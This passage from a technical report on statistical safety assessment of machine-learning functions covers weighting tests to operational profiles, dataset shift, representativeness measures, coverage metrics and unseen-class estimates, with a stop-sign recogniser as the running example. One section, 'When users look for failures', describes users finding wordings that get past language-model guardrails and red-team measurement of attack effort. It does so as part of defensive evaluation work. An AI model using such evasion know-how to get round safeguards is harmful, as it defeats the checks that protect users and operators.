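The weighted estimate from the 100,000 images varies from test to test as much as an estimate from about 15,900 signs chosen at random from the fleet's own traffic. This effective sample size does not yet account for label errors or correlation between images.

A common shortcut, named after the statistician Leslie Kish, needs only the weights:

effective sample size = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

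The formula gives about 27,900 here, which is far too optimistic. It assumes no correlation between the weights and the outcome, according to the documentation of *balance* (2023), a survey-statistics package. In the stop-sign test the two are closely related, since the night images have both the large weights and most of the misses. The same will often be true of safety functions, because difficult conditions tend to be rare in convenient data.

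Kish's formula can also understate the effective sample size. *Effective sample size approximations as entropy measures* (2026) points out that the true effective size can exceed the number of samples if testers choose their samples well. Suppose the developer takes 60% of the 100,000 images at night, although the fleet meets only 40% of its signs then. After weighting, the test is as informative as 116,500 random encounters, but Kish's formula gives 85,700. *DeepSample* (2024) compares similar sampling schemes for neural networks, in which testers select some inputs more often than others and correct for it in the estimate.

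Importance sampling works best when testers can guess where the failures are. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) uses a surrogate model to make that guess and shows that, in the ideal case, the statistical margin shrinks in proportion to 1/N instead of 1/√N. A bad guess leaves some failures with very large weights. In *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026), the margin for sampling error grows linearly with the largest weight allowed.

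The estimate of 0.0026 assumes that the weights are right. If the fleet encounters half of its signs at night, the estimate is too low by 0.1 × (0.005 − 0.001) = 0.0004. *Weighted Bayesian Conformal Prediction* (2026) derives a general result of this form, in which the resulting error is the product of the error in the weights and the difference between the groups. Wrong weights do not affect the estimate when the groups have the same miss rate, so effort spent on estimating the profile should go first to conditions that change the miss rate.

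Weighting cannot correct for a condition that the test set lacks entirely. When developers estimate weights by comparing a sample of test images with a sample from the road, they may not notice that the condition is missing. *Weight Clipping for Robust Conformal Inference under Unbounded Covariate Shifts* (2026) constructs a case in which, at least 23% of the time, the first sample contains nothing from a region that appears in the second. The estimated weights can then be badly wrong.

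### When the answer changes

In all these examples the operational mix changes but the recogniser's chance of missing a sign in a given class stays the same. *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers* (2021) defines the two kinds of change that are easiest to handle. In covariate shift, the frequencies of the inputs change while the relation between an input and its right answer does not. In prior probability shift, the frequencies of the right answers change, for instance because a new district has twice as many stop signs per mile. If the signs look the same, the number of misses per mile doubles, but the recogniser's pfd stays the same because it counts only occasions with a sign.

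Concept shift is a change in the right answer for a given input. Suppose a road authority starts requiring vehicles to obey the small stop signs that road workers hold. Photographs of these signs, previously irrelevant to the test, are now demands that the recogniser may never have learned to handle. Weighting the old results cannot reveal this, because the old labels are wrong under the new rule. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) reports no known method for estimating how common each class is under concept shift.

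The chance of failure within a class can also change while the right answers stay the same. If the fleet switches to a cheaper camera and the miss rate at night doubles to 0.010, the pfd becomes 0.6 × 0.001 + 0.4 × 0.010 = 0.0046. The weighted estimate stays at 0.0026, however many images from the old camera go into it.

A frozen recogniser, though, always produces the same output from the same pixels. In terms of pixels, the cheaper camera has only changed which images arrive, which is covariate shift. It looks like a change in the chance of failure because the class "night" does not record which camera was used. Weighting would work again if the test set included images from both cameras and the classes recorded the camera. So whether weighting can repair a mismatch depends partly on how well the assessor has described the inputs. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular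 Y|X-Shifts* (2024) makes a related point about tabular data, where missing variables and hidden causes often change the relation between inputs and answers. In computer vision, by contrast, people label different images fairly consistently, and changes in the inputs are more common.

Labelled data from operation can be used to separate the two effects, as *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023) does for drops in a model's performance. The fleet's new pfd of 0.0046 is 0.0034 higher than the raw test rate of 0.0012. The different share of night signs accounts for 0.0014 of this increase, and the higher miss rate at night accounts for the remaining 0.0020. Reweighting the existing test results can correct for the change in share, but the higher miss rate requires new tests.

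### Matching neuron activations

Labelled data from operation are often unavailable, and a manufacturer may not even be able to store the images. In *Safety Performance of Neural Networks in the Presence of Covariate Shift*, Cheng, Ruess and Theodorou (2023) propose recording how strongly selected neurons respond during operation. The device stores only a histogram for each neuron, not the images. An optimisation program then finds the smallest number of test items to remove so that the remaining test set matches operation, to within a small tolerance, in every bar of every histogram. The developer recalculates the failure rate on the remaining items.

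Cheng and colleagues tried this on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Their test set had a much larger share of sevens, eights and nines than the 5,300 images that stood in for operation. They matched 20 neurons near the output to within one percentage point, which usually took less than 15 minutes on a laptop. In most trials, the mix of digits in the reduced test set moved closer to that in operation, even though the program did not use the digit labels to choose which images to remove. They take this as a sign that the recalculated failure rate would also be more accurate, but they did not report that rate.

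Removing test items to correct the mix can discard most of the data. To make the mostly-day stop-sign test match the fleet's mix, the developer would keep all 5,000 night images but only 7,500 of the 95,000 day images. This leaves 12,500 images, which is the number of relevant tests (N/S) in Bishop and Povyakalo's calculation and less than the effective sample size of 15,900 from weighting. Matching each neuron's responses separately also does not guarantee that combinations of responses match, such as those produced by a faded sign in rain.

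A further difficulty for a stop-sign recogniser is that the claim concerns only images that contain a sign, and a vehicle on the road cannot identify the images in which it missed one. Histograms of the detected signs would leave out these missed signs, which are the cases that matter, and histograms of all images would mostly describe scenes without a sign. Developers could perhaps use a map of known signs to select the images that should contain one.

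### Certificates under shift

Priye, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Available Guardrails*, measured how the two kinds of change affect a statistical certificate that at least 90% of the answers a model gives are correct. The models they studied decline to answer unless a score suggests the answer is reliable. One set of experiments used CLINC150, a collection of requests to a digital assistant, some of them outside the assistant's scope.

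Priye and colleagues first raised the share of out-of-scope requests to 30%, without changing what in-scope or out-of-scope requests looked like. Under the old certificate, only 75.3% of the answers were correct. Weighting with the true shares raised this to 93.5%, but the model then answered only 45.5% of requests. When they estimated the weights instead, the model answered 68.7% of requests and 86.7% of those answers were correct, which is below the certified level. The collection already contains this kind of mismatch, since 18.2% of requests in its official test set are out of scope, compared with 6.25% in the data from which they drew their certification samples.

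They then left the inputs unchanged and turned a fraction of the confident correct answers into errors. Input weights cannot correct for this change because they all stay at 1. When 5% of these answers changed, new labels brought accuracy back to 91.3%, but only 51.7% of requests received an answer. When 10% changed, none of the repetitions produced a certificate. A monitor that checked labels for 5% of the traffic detected such changes slowly. For a shift of 2.5%, its detection rate within 2,000 probes was 11.3%.

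These certificates allow an error rate of 10%, fifty times the stop-sign target. A change that turned 0.2% of correct detections into misses would use up the recogniser's entire permitted error rate, and a monitor would need far more labels to detect it.

Separate guarantees for each condition also require more data. With a permitted error rate of 10% and a true rate of 5%, Priye and colleagues calculate that a single group needs 179 examples for an 80% chance of a certificate. With fifty groups, each needs 450. If the true rate is 9%, each of the fifty needs 13,407. A developer who certifies day, night, rain and snow separately, to be ready for any mix of them, therefore needs a function whose error rate is clearly below the limit in every condition.

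### When users look for failures

Companies often place a guardrail in front of a language model, which is a smaller classifier that tries to block harmful requests. The guardrail fails when it lets one through. People who want a harmful answer have a reason to look for wording that gets past it, and sometimes they do, whereas drivers do not normally look for stop signs that their car will miss.

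The operational profile then depends on the function's weaknesses. Suppose harmful requests come in 1,000 equally common styles, and the guardrail always blocks 999 of them and always lets the other one through. Its pfd is 0.001. If users discover that style and share it until half of all harmful requests use it, the pfd rises to 0.5, although the guardrail has not changed. Even if no style always gets through, a user who can try 1,000 different wordings, each with an independent 0.001 chance of success, has a 63% chance of getting through at least once.

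Bishop and Povyakalo's remedy for an unknown profile is to test every class as though it might make up all of the demand. This would address the first problem if someone could list the classes, but attackers keep adding new ones. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a commercial guardrail whose operators dealt with 15 new threat scenarios in two months. Some attacks put a familiar request into an unfamiliar form, such as classical Chinese. Others were ordinary in form but concerned a kind of harm missing from the training data. Weights based on the previous month's traffic would have been zero for all of these.

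A random sample of one month's requests can still support a claim about that month, but a claim about the future needs an assumption about how attackers will behave, or a different measure. *Towards operational measures of computer security* (Littlewood, Brocklehurst and colleagues, 1993) tentatively suggests applying reliability theory to security, using the effort an attacker spends before a breach instead of the time before a failure.

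Recent work on language models measures something similar. In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025), a red team plays the part of attackers and tries to evade the safeguards. The developer records how many harmful requests each member gets answered in a given time, plots success against effort, and adjusts the curve for other defences, such as banning accounts. This method does not require knowing how often each request occurs, but the requests must represent what real attackers would want, and the red team must be about as capable as those attackers. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) gives testers extra advantages, such as full knowledge of the defences, to allow for attackers who try harder. It adds that more research is needed to turn the measured difficulty of an attack into an overall level of risk.

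## How can the representativeness of a test set be measured?

Correcting for a mismatched test set requires knowing how often each kind of input occurs in use. A developer can count the night scenes in a test set, but can only estimate the share of stop signs that drivers will encounter at night. *Robust Dynamic Selection of Tested Modules in Software Testing* (2013) points out that knowing a program's exact operational profile before its release is difficult, if not impossible. Any measurement of representativeness therefore compares the test set with a distribution of inputs in use that is partly unknown.

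Engineers can model the operating conditions from published statistics and expert knowledge, or collect a sample from operation and calculate how much the test set differs from it.

### A statistical model of railway scenes

Wiesbrock develops the modelling approach for automatic trains, which must detect signals and obstacles along the track. The model starts from an ontology, a structured description of the things that can occur in a scene, their properties and their relations. A signal, for example, has a type, a state and a position, and the modeller divides its distance from the train into ranges such as "short" and "long". Each combination of values is a class, and every scene belongs to exactly one class, so the classes partition the operational design domain.

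Test engineers have long used partitions to look for faults. Wiesbrock adds a probability to each class and calls the result a probabilistically extended ontology (PEON). This is simple with few classes. In the earlier example of cats and dogs, three in seven animals are dogs, so if a third of dogs are black, the class "black dog" has a probability of 1/7. But twenty properties with two values each make more than a million classes, too many to look up the frequency of each.

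The modeller therefore enters a marginal distribution for each property, which gives how often each value occurs regardless of the other properties. Weather services know how often it rains in Germany, and wind speeds follow a known family of distributions. Left and right bends are equally common because trains run in both directions.

The modeller then describes how the properties depend on each other. Some dependencies are logical rules, such as no snow in warm weather. Others are rough curves, such as temperature rising towards midday and falling towards night. For each curve, an optimisation program searches for a joint distribution of temperature and time of day that lies as close to the curve as possible while keeping both marginal distributions exactly as entered. A noise setting spreads the result, since some mornings are warm. The program combines these pieces into a Bayesian network,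 a set of conditional probabilities from which a computer can draw scenes one property at a time.

The marginal distributions take priority over the rules. If a modeller enters snow for 30% of the time and cold weather for 20%, no joint distribution can satisfy the rule that snow falls only in cold weather, so the program returns the closest fit, in which some snow falls in warm weather.

To create a test, the computer draws a class, such as a scene with a fast car, and picks a value from the range that class covers, such as 87 km/h from 50 to 150 km/h. A simulator can then turn the scene into images. A German research project, AI-LOK, used a rudimentary model in this way to generate tests for a railway object detector.

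### How many tests, and how fine a model?

If the tests are a random sample from the model, ordinary statistics determine how many are enough. Wiesbrock gives a formula for a function whose true failure probability p is well below the permitted value p₀, for instance half of it:

n ≥ (z₁₋α √(p(1 − p)) + z₁₋β √(p₀(1 − p₀)))² / (p₀ − p)²

Here α is the acceptable risk of rejecting this good function, β is the acceptable risk of passing one that fails at the rate p₀, and the z values are the matching quantiles of the normal distribution. For the stop-sign target of 0.002 at 99.99% confidence, β is 0.0001. A recogniser with a pfd of 0.001 would need about 47,600 images to have a 95% chance of passing.

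Wiesbrock and Großmann (2024) give an example of a much weaker stopping rule in *Outline of an Independent Systematic Blackbox Test for ML-based Systems*. The developer claims a failure rate between 4.5% and 5.5%, and the tester runs 9,326 tests and allows up to 513 failures. That limit is 5.5% of the tests, so a function with a true failure rate at the top of the claimed range would pass about half the time.

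The developer can also use the model to re-weight old test results, after assigning each existing test item to a class. Wiesbrock notes that labeling existing items is easier than creating a new representative test set, but that the significance of the results changes and has to be recalculated.

It is harder to decide how finely to divide the scenes. Wiesbrock proposes a uniformity hypothesis, under which the modeller keeps dividing until all scenes in a class are likely to have the same failure rate. It then makes no difference to the failure rate whether the fast car drives at 87 or 140 km/h. Wiesbrock admits that hardly anyone could do this systematically with realistic resources, and recommends making the model as fine as possible.

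A failure-rate claim does not need the full hypothesis if the scenes within each class are a random sample from real use. Their average failure rate is then an unbiased estimate for that class, even when some scenes are harder than others. Scenes from a simulator or an archive chosen for convenience are not such a sample, so a claim based on them depends heavily on the hypothesis.

### Experiments with photographs

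Wiesbrock and Großmann compared ways of selecting test images for an object detector, using COCO, a public collection of everyday photographs. Combinatorial selection included every combination of two, three or four label values at least once, depending on the setting. Its quality figures did not match those from random samples of the same size, and the selected images became less typical of the collection as the combinations grew larger.

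They then took a network that classifies pedestrians by attributes such as age and clothing, trained on a collection called PETA. The developer's accuracy of about 0.955 served as the reference, and they compared five ways of selecting images:

| Selection of test images | Agreement with the reference of about 0.955 |
|---|---|
| All label values equally often | Clearly different |
| Each label at its frequency in PETA | Much closer |
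| Each label at an estimated frequency | Much closer, about the same as with PETA's own frequencies |
| Estimated frequencies and dependencies between labels | Closer still |
| Random images from PETA | Follows the collection by design |

The frequency estimates came from web statistics and the experimenters' own experience, so even rough estimates helped. Grube, Massah and colleagues (2024) conclude from this work in *On a Systematic Test of ML-Based Systems* that the statistical properties of the test data significantly influence the result.

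However, all the PETA test images came from the training data, and the reference accuracy described the same collection. The experiment therefore shows that a rough model can reproduce the average of a known collection, but not how well it would predict accuracy on a street. Safety claims also require much smaller errors. An error of one percentage point would hardly matter for an accuracy of 0.955, but it is five times the whole stop-sign target. Wiesbrock still lists a thorough trial on a concrete AI system as the next step.

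### Distance from observed operation

Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Khastgir and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Measurement of Scenario Suite Representativeness for Autonomous Systems*, express representativeness as a distance. They describe driving scenarios by weather, type of road, time of day, traffic and speed. Each factor has two values, which makes 32 classes. If πₖ is the share of class k in the test set and θₖ its share in operation, the total variation distance is:

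D = ½ × (|π₁ − θ₁| + |π₂ − θ₂| + … + |π₃₂ − θ₃₂|)

D is 0 if the shares are identical and 1 if no class occurs in both. The stop-sign test set is 95% daytime and the delivery fleet meets 40% of its signs at night, so D is ½ × (0.35 + 0.35) = 0.35.

In a very large test, the raw failure rate can differ from the pfd by at most this distance, D, times the difference between the highest and lowest class failure rates. In the fleet example, that is 0.35 × (0.005 − 0.001) = 0.0014, which equals the gap between the test result of 0.0012 and the fleet's pfd of 0.0026. If nothing is known about the class failure rates, their difference could be as large as 1, and the error as large as D.

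With 32 classes and few observations from operation, some classes will be nearly empty. Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues therefore start with a prior guess yₖ for each class and treat the guess as worth n₀ observations. After n real observations, of which kₖ belong to class k, the estimate is:

θₖ = (n₀yₖ + kₖ) / (n₀ + n)

The estimate starts close to the guess and follows the observations more closely as they accumulate. Because nobody knows how much trust the guess deserves, D is calculated for the whole range of n₀ from 5 to 20 and reported as an interval.

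Their numerical example has 1,600 synthetic scenarios in which difficult conditions are deliberately overrepresented. For instance, adverse weather has 1.4 times its normal weight, and night has 1.25 times. They obtain a distance between 0.00114 and 0.00452 and conclude that the scenarios are highly representative. A second measure, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each distribution with the average of the two, is at most 0.00004.

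These distances are implausibly small. Even a perfectly random sample of 1,600 scenarios would typically differ from the true class shares by about 0.05 through chance alone. The example probably uses the counts from the 1,600 test scenarios as the observations from operation. The formula would then move the estimated class shares in operation almost all the way to the test set's shares, shrinking D to n₀/(n₀ + 1,600) times the distance between the test set and the prior guess. That factor is between 0.3% and 1.2%, and the reported distances grow with n₀ in the same way. The distance between the test set and the prior guess, calculated directly from the published frequencies and weights, is about 0.11.

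Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues leave the dependence between test set and operational data to future work. Their method would give a meaningful distance if it used a separate log from operation. The interval would still be too narrow because it reflects only the uncertainty about n₀. The example keeps the guess itself fixed and compares average shares without allowing for sampling error.

A distance of 0.0045 is also large for a safety claim. If the missing 0.45% of operation consisted of signs that the recogniser always misses, the pfd would be 0.0045 higher than the test result, more than twice the permitted total.

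### Why finding no difference does not establish a match

For features that do not fall naturally into a few classes, such as brightness or the activity of a network's neurons, developers can use a two-sample test, which checks whether two samples could plausibly have come from the same distribution. *Kernel Tests of Equivalence* (Liu and Gandy, 2026) explains a common version based on the maximum mean discrepancy, which uses a formula to score the similarity of any two images. The developer adds the average similarity between pairs of test images to that between pairs of operational images, then subtracts twice the average similarity between a test image and an operational one. With a suitable formula, the result for very large samples is zero only if the distributions are the same.

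The usual statistical test assumes that the test set and operation have the same distribution, and checks for evidence against this. It may find none because the samples are small. Suppose drivers meet 20% of stop signs at night, only 5% of the scenes in the test set are at night, and the developer has a log of 20 signs from operation. At the usual 5% significance level, the test reveals the mismatch only if at least four of the 20 signs were met at night, and 41% of such logs contain fewer than four.

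Large samples cause the opposite problem. With a million logged signs, the test would almost certainly reject a test set with 5.0% night scenes if the true share were 5.1%, although this would change the recogniser's pfd by only 0.000004.

An equivalence test starts from the opposite assumption, that the distributions differ by at least a chosen margin. The developer may claim a match only if the data are inconsistent with that assumption. For the stop-sign recogniser, an error of five percentage points in the night share changes the pfd by 0.0002, a tenth of the target, so five points might be a reasonable margin. If the true share and the test share are both 20%, the developer needs about 550 independent logged signs for an 80% chance of demonstrating the match at 95% confidence.

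Liu and Gandy extend such tests to whole distributions. They found that if the threshold is calculated with a normal approximation, the simpler method, the test can declare matches too often when the margin is small. Resampling controls the error rate but detects fewer true matches. They also propose setting the margin from the smallest difference the test can reliably detect. That suits many scientific uses, but a safety margin should depend on how much a mismatch could change the pfd, and a given discrepancy between similarity scores doesn't correspond to a fixed number of missed signs.

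Showing that two distributions are close takes far more data than checking whether they are identical. *The Price of Tolerance in Distribution Testing* (Canonne, Jain and colleagues, 2021) studies tests that compare samples with a known distribution over n classes. Telling an exact match from a clear mismatch takes a number of samples roughly proportional to √n. If the test must also accept distributions that are close but not identical, the number rises to roughly n/log n. For a million classes, leaving out constant factors, that is about 1,000 samples against 70,000. A developer who wants a detailed comparison therefore needs a lot of logged data, or has to settle for less detail by merging classes.

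### Missing features, dependence and borrowed frequencies

Both approaches compare only the features that someone chose to record. Suppose half of the stop signs that drivers meet at night are on lit streets, where the recogniser misses 0.002 of them, and half are on unlit streets, where it misses 0.008. The average at night is 0.005, as before. If 80% of the night images in the test come from lit streets, the measured rate at night is only 0.0032. The estimate for the delivery fleet is then 0.6 × 0.001 + 0.4 × 0.0032 = 0.0019, which passes, although the fleet's pfd is 0.0026. Comparing the shares of day and night would not reveal the error, because they could match exactly and give a distance of zero.

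Keeping raw recordings offers some protection against leaving an important condition out of the classes. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) describes a large American field trial of connected vehicles that recorded video and sensor data, the latter ten times a second. Analysts later reviewed the recordings and added the lighting, weather and road geometry. A developer with such recordings can add street lighting to the classes after discovering that it matters, which is impossible with only a table of day and night counts.

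Knowing the frequency of each feature separately is not enough either. Suppose rain and night each account for 20% of encounters, and another recogniser misses 0.02 of the signs on rainy nights and 0.0005 of all others. If rain and night are independent, 4% of encounters are on rainy nights and the pfd is 0.0013. If it rains in half of the night encounters, 10% of encounters are on rainy nights and the pfd is 0.0025. The separate frequencies allow any share of rainy nights from 0 to 20%, and so any pfd from 0.0005 to 0.0044.

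The models capture only some of these links. In the example by Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues, weather and speed depend on the type of road and traffic depends on the time of day, but adverse weather is as common by day as by night. Wiesbrock's railway model does not account for cars slowing down as they approach a crossing. Results in the PETA experiment improved when the model included dependencies, which suggests that such omissions matter.

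Published frequencies may also measure how much of the time a condition holds instead of how many encounters happen under it. Wiesbrock derives the probability of each time of day from its length. Applied to stop signs, this would put about half of all encounters at night instead of 20%, and the estimated pfd would be 0.0030 instead of 0.0018. Overestimating the pfd is a safe error, but the same method would underestimate the share of encounters during rush hour, which is short and busy. Weather statistics likewise give the share of hours with rain, and drivers may travel more or less than usual when it rains.

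When no figures exist, Wiesbrock often assumes that all values are equally likely, and Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues suggest doing the same for the prior guess. But assuming equal shares is still a definite claim about traffic, and it depends on how the classes are divided. With 32 classes, each gets 3.1%, and splitting one class into two roughly doubles its total share. When experts can give only a range, it is better to keep the range.

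### From uncertain frequencies to an uncertain pfd

Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *More Agents, More Reliable?*, use a method that needs no prior guess about the shares. If m of M logged demands belong to a class, its expected share lies between these limits:

m / (M + s) and (m + s) / (M + s)

The number s sets the weight given to the lack of prior knowledge. The lower and upper limits are the shares of demands in the class if s more demands were added to the log and either none or all of them belonged to the class.

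For the stop-sign recogniser, the pfd is 0.001 + 0.004 × the night share, so each limit on the share converts into a limit on the pfd. The table uses s = 2 and, for comparison, an exact 95% binomial interval, with the day and night miss rates treated as known.

| Logged signs | At night | Night share, s = 2 | Resulting pfd | Night share, 95% binomial | Resulting pfd |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 17–33% | 0.0017–0.0023 | 3–56% | 0.0011–0.0032 |
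| 100 | 20 | 19.6–21.6% | 0.0018–0.0019 | 13–29% | 0.0015–0.0022 |
| 1,000 | 200 | 20.0–20.2% | 0.0018 | 18–23% | 0.0017–0.0019 |

The binomial intervals are much wider because they account for chance in which signs the log contains. The limits with s = 2 account only for uncertainty about the starting point, so they are too narrow to support a safety claim on their own. With 100 logged signs, these limits suggest that the recogniser meets its target, but the binomial interval is too wide to show whether it does.

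With more than two classes, the assessor finds the highest pfd by first giving every class its lowest possible share. The assessor then raises the share of the class with the highest failure rate up to its upper limit, and continues with the next highest until the shares add up to 1. Starting with the lowest failure rates instead gives the lowest pfd.

Tunctürk and colleagues assess a system in which three language models read official web pages about chemicals and vote on the hazard statements for each substance. They assume, without a log of actual requests, that 20% of requests concern substances with a single hazard statement, and obtain a probability of failure on demand (pfd) between 0.036 and 0.062. When they let this share vary from 5% to 35%, the width of the interval grows from 0.0264 to 0.0382. Most of the uncertainty in their example therefore comes from the failure rates within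 each class of request.

A stop-sign developer also has to combine the uncertainty in the failure rates with the uncertainty in the night share. The mostly-day test of 100,000 images gave upper limits on the pfd of 0.0015 by day and 0.0101 by night, at 99.99% confidence overall. If the night share is exactly 20%, the upper limit on the overall pfd is 0.0032. With the 100-sign log, the night share could be as high as 29%, which raises the limit to 0.0040.

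The confidence also falls, because the risks of error add up. The upper end of a 95% interval falls below the true value up to 2.5% of the time, so the combined claim has a guaranteed confidence of only about 97.5%, however many images the developer tests. To stay near 99.99%, the developer needs an equally reliable limit on the night share, which requires a wider interval or a longer log.

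## What does coverage add, and what do missing conditions cost?

A representative test set may contain no example of a rare condition, as the snow example showed. Suppose that in one encounter in 20,000 the low sun is directly behind the stop sign, and the recogniser always misses the sign in this glare. It misses 0.001 of all other signs, so its pfd is 0.00105. A random sample of 10,000 encounters has a 61% chance of containing no sign in glare.

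A test set with 1,000 images of each of ten conditions, including glare, reveals the fault immediately. But the miss rate on this set is 10%, almost 100 times the pfd.

The random sample still supports a correct claim, since glare adds only 0.00005 to the pfd. But the pfd is an average, and these misses all happen in the same circumstances. On a road that runs towards the evening sun, every car may miss the same sign for several minutes. A second camera would face the same glare, so it might miss the sign too. Designers who know about the glare can add a different kind of sensor or exclude such conditions from the ODD.

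Missing conditions also raise the calculated limit when an assessor adds up the pfd class by class. If a class has no tests, the assessor cannot rule out that the recogniser always fails there, so the class adds its full share of encounters in use to the limit. If snow affects one encounter in 1,000, leaving it out of the tests adds 0.001 to the limit, which is half the target.

### Counting conditions and combinations

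The simplest coverage measure is the share of ODD classes that contain at least one test item. *Tree-Based Scenario Classification* (2023) gives the example of a left turn with three features, such as oncoming traffic, that may each be present or absent. These combine into eight classes, so a database that contains only one class has 12.5% coverage.

Full coverage soon becomes impossible. Cheng, Huang and Yasuoka (2018), in *Quantitative Projection Coverage for Testing ML-enabled Autonomous Systems*, calculate that 20 conditions with three values each make 3.49 billion classes. Combinatorial coverage, also called t-way coverage, counts only the combinations of t conditions at a time. With t = 2, the test set must include night with rain and night with a faded sign, but not necessarily a faded sign on a rainy night. The 20 conditions make 1,710 such pairs and 30,780 triples. (The paper prints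 10,260 triples, apparently by mistake.)

Each image covers 190 of the 1,710 pairs, so fewer than 20 well-chosen images can cover them all. That is far too few to support a failure-rate claim. Even 20 random images without a miss would show only that the pfd is below 14%, at 95% confidence.

Cheng, Huang and Yasuoka's own measure, k-projection coverage, requires more than one image where experts consider a combination important. Each value of a condition has a weight, and multiplying the weights gives the number of images required. If night and rain both have a weight of 3, the test set needs nine images of rainy nights. The coverage is then:

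Σ min(images present, images required) / Σ images required

The sums run over all combinations of k conditions. In one of the paper's examples, a set of six data points covers three conditions, each with three possible values, and every value has a weight of 2. The set has 15 of the 18 required points (83%) for single conditions and 18 of 108 (17%) for pairs. The weights express importance, not frequency, so even a set with full coverage needs re-weighting before it can give a failure rate.

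Combinatorial testing is useful if most failures depend on only a few conditions at once. Some evidence supports this for neural networks. *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that compresses each image to a few numerical features and counts the combinations of feature values in the test set. It reports that this coverage correlates strongly with fault detection. However, the features come from a second neural network, not from a list that engineers wrote.

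When people write the list of conditions, they can leave out an important one without lowering the coverage figure. Sahu and Carlan (2024), in *Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components*, examined a model that marks railway tracks in images. Their labels could form 714 pairs, and the data contained 712 of them. But the weather labels were only sunny, rainy and cloudy. When Sahu and Carlan added artificial fog to the test images, the average overlap between the model's marked areas and the correct ones fell from 57.7% to 43.9%.

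### Neuron coverage

Some measures don't need a list of conditions because they measure activity inside the network. *DeepXplore* (2017) introduced neuron coverage, the share of neurons whose output exceeds a chosen threshold for at least one test input. It is modelled on code coverage, the share of a program's lines that a test executes. Code coverage is almost useless for a neural network because nearly every input runs the same lines. Neuron coverage did vary between networks, with the 10,000 test images of handwritten digits in MNIST activating 57.7%, 76.4% and 83.6% of the neurons in three of them.

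High neuron coverage can be very easy to reach. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) cites experiments in which 25 random inputs activated almost all the neurons, and reports that unusual behaviour can still appear after coverage reaches 100%. The large difference from the MNIST figures suggests that coverage depends heavily on the network and the threshold.

Coverage is only weakly linked to failures. *Is Neuron Coverage Needed to Make Person Detection More Robust?* (2022) describes experiments by Li and colleagues on natural inputs, where a test set's coverage did not correlate with the number of inputs the network misclassified. This finding is the most relevant to a failure-rate claim, because most other studies judge coverage by how well a network withstands deliberately altered images. *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*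 (2019) found that higher coverage went with slightly lower robustness on one such measure, with correlations between −0.16 and −0.29.

In *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2022) repeated earlier experiments with four datasets and nine models. They retrained models on two sets of generated tests, one that raised coverage and one that did not, and found no significant difference in the quality of the resulting models. Methods that ignored coverage and used the network's gradients to look for harmful changes to an image also found more failures. A later survey, *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025), describes the evidence linking coverage to model quality as generally "discouraging".

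More elaborate coverage measures can have mathematical problems too. Kim and colleagues criticise Neural Coverage, a 2023 measure based on how much the outputs of neurons vary, separately and together. Suppose two tests produce outputs of +10 and −10 in a neuron, giving a variance of 100. Adding two tests with outputs of +5 and −5 reduces the variance to 62.5, so measured coverage drops even though the test set has grown. The measure's designers proposed ignoring tests that lower the value. Measured coverage then depends on the order of the tests, and Kim and colleagues found that changing the order could lower it by up to 10.42%.

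### How much of operation has nobody recorded?

Coverage of a list says nothing about conditions missing from the list, but a random log from operation makes it possible to estimate how common they are. The Good–Turing estimate divides the number of classes that appear exactly once by the number of records:

estimated unseen share = classes seen once / n

A class with frequency p is absent from n independent records with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so the expected total frequency of the unseen classes is the sum of p(1 − p)ⁿ over all classes. The expected number of classes seen once, divided by n, is the sum of p(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹. When n is large, the two are almost equal. Good and Turing worked on this problem while trying to break the German Enigma ciphers (Bubeck, Ernst and Garivier, 2012, *Optimal Discovery with Probabilistic Expert Advice*).

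Suppose a log of 10,000 independent encounters with stop signs contains 40 classes that appear only once. We would then estimate that about 0.4% of encounters belong to classes absent from the log. If the developer has tested only the recorded classes and cannot exclude failure in the others, the pfd could be 0.004, twice the target, even if the recogniser never fails in a recorded class.

The estimate is also uncertain. According to Bubeck and colleagues, the following limit holds with probability at least 1 − δ, whatever the class frequencies are:

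unseen share ≤ classes seen once / n + (1 + √2) × √(ln(4/δ) / n)

For the log of 10,000 encounters, the limit is 5.5% at 95% confidence and 8.3% at 99.99% confidence. The developer would need 6.4 million records to lower the limit to 0.2% at 95% confidence, even if no class appeared exactly once.

This formula is very conservative because it must hold for every possible set of frequencies. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) shows that the average squared error of the Good–Turing estimate is at most 0.6179/n, so the typical error for 10,000 records is no more than 0.8 percentage points. *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) derives a tighter limit that depends on the number of classes seen at least twice. With about 160 such classes, the 95% limit falls to roughly 1%, which is still five times the target.

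### When unseen classes matter

The problem largely disappears if the developer tests the recogniser on the same 10,000 random encounters. Each class that appears only once would have been unseen without that one record, so the results for these 40 classes indicate how the recogniser performs in classes that have not yet appeared. If it always failed in unfamiliar classes, it would probably miss about 40 of these signs, but a test of 10,000 images allows only five misses in total.

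The Good–Turing argument matters most when the log supplies only the list of conditions and the test images come from elsewhere, such as a test track, an archive or a simulator. Training on the log would also invalidate the 40 results, because the recogniser would then have been tested on its training examples.

Software testers use the same estimate with automatically generated inputs. *STADS* (2018) treats each new path through a program as a newly discovered species and estimates the chance that the next input will find another. If no test has exposed an error, this estimate is also an upper limit on the chance that the next test will expose one, according to *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018). But the estimate applies to inputs that the testing tool generates, and the mix of inputs in actual use may be very different.

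The estimated unseen share depends on the choice of classes. It is 100% if every slightly different image counts as its own class, because each class then appears only once, and zero if the only classes are day and night. The classes need to be fine enough to separate conditions that affect the recogniser, and coarse enough to recur.

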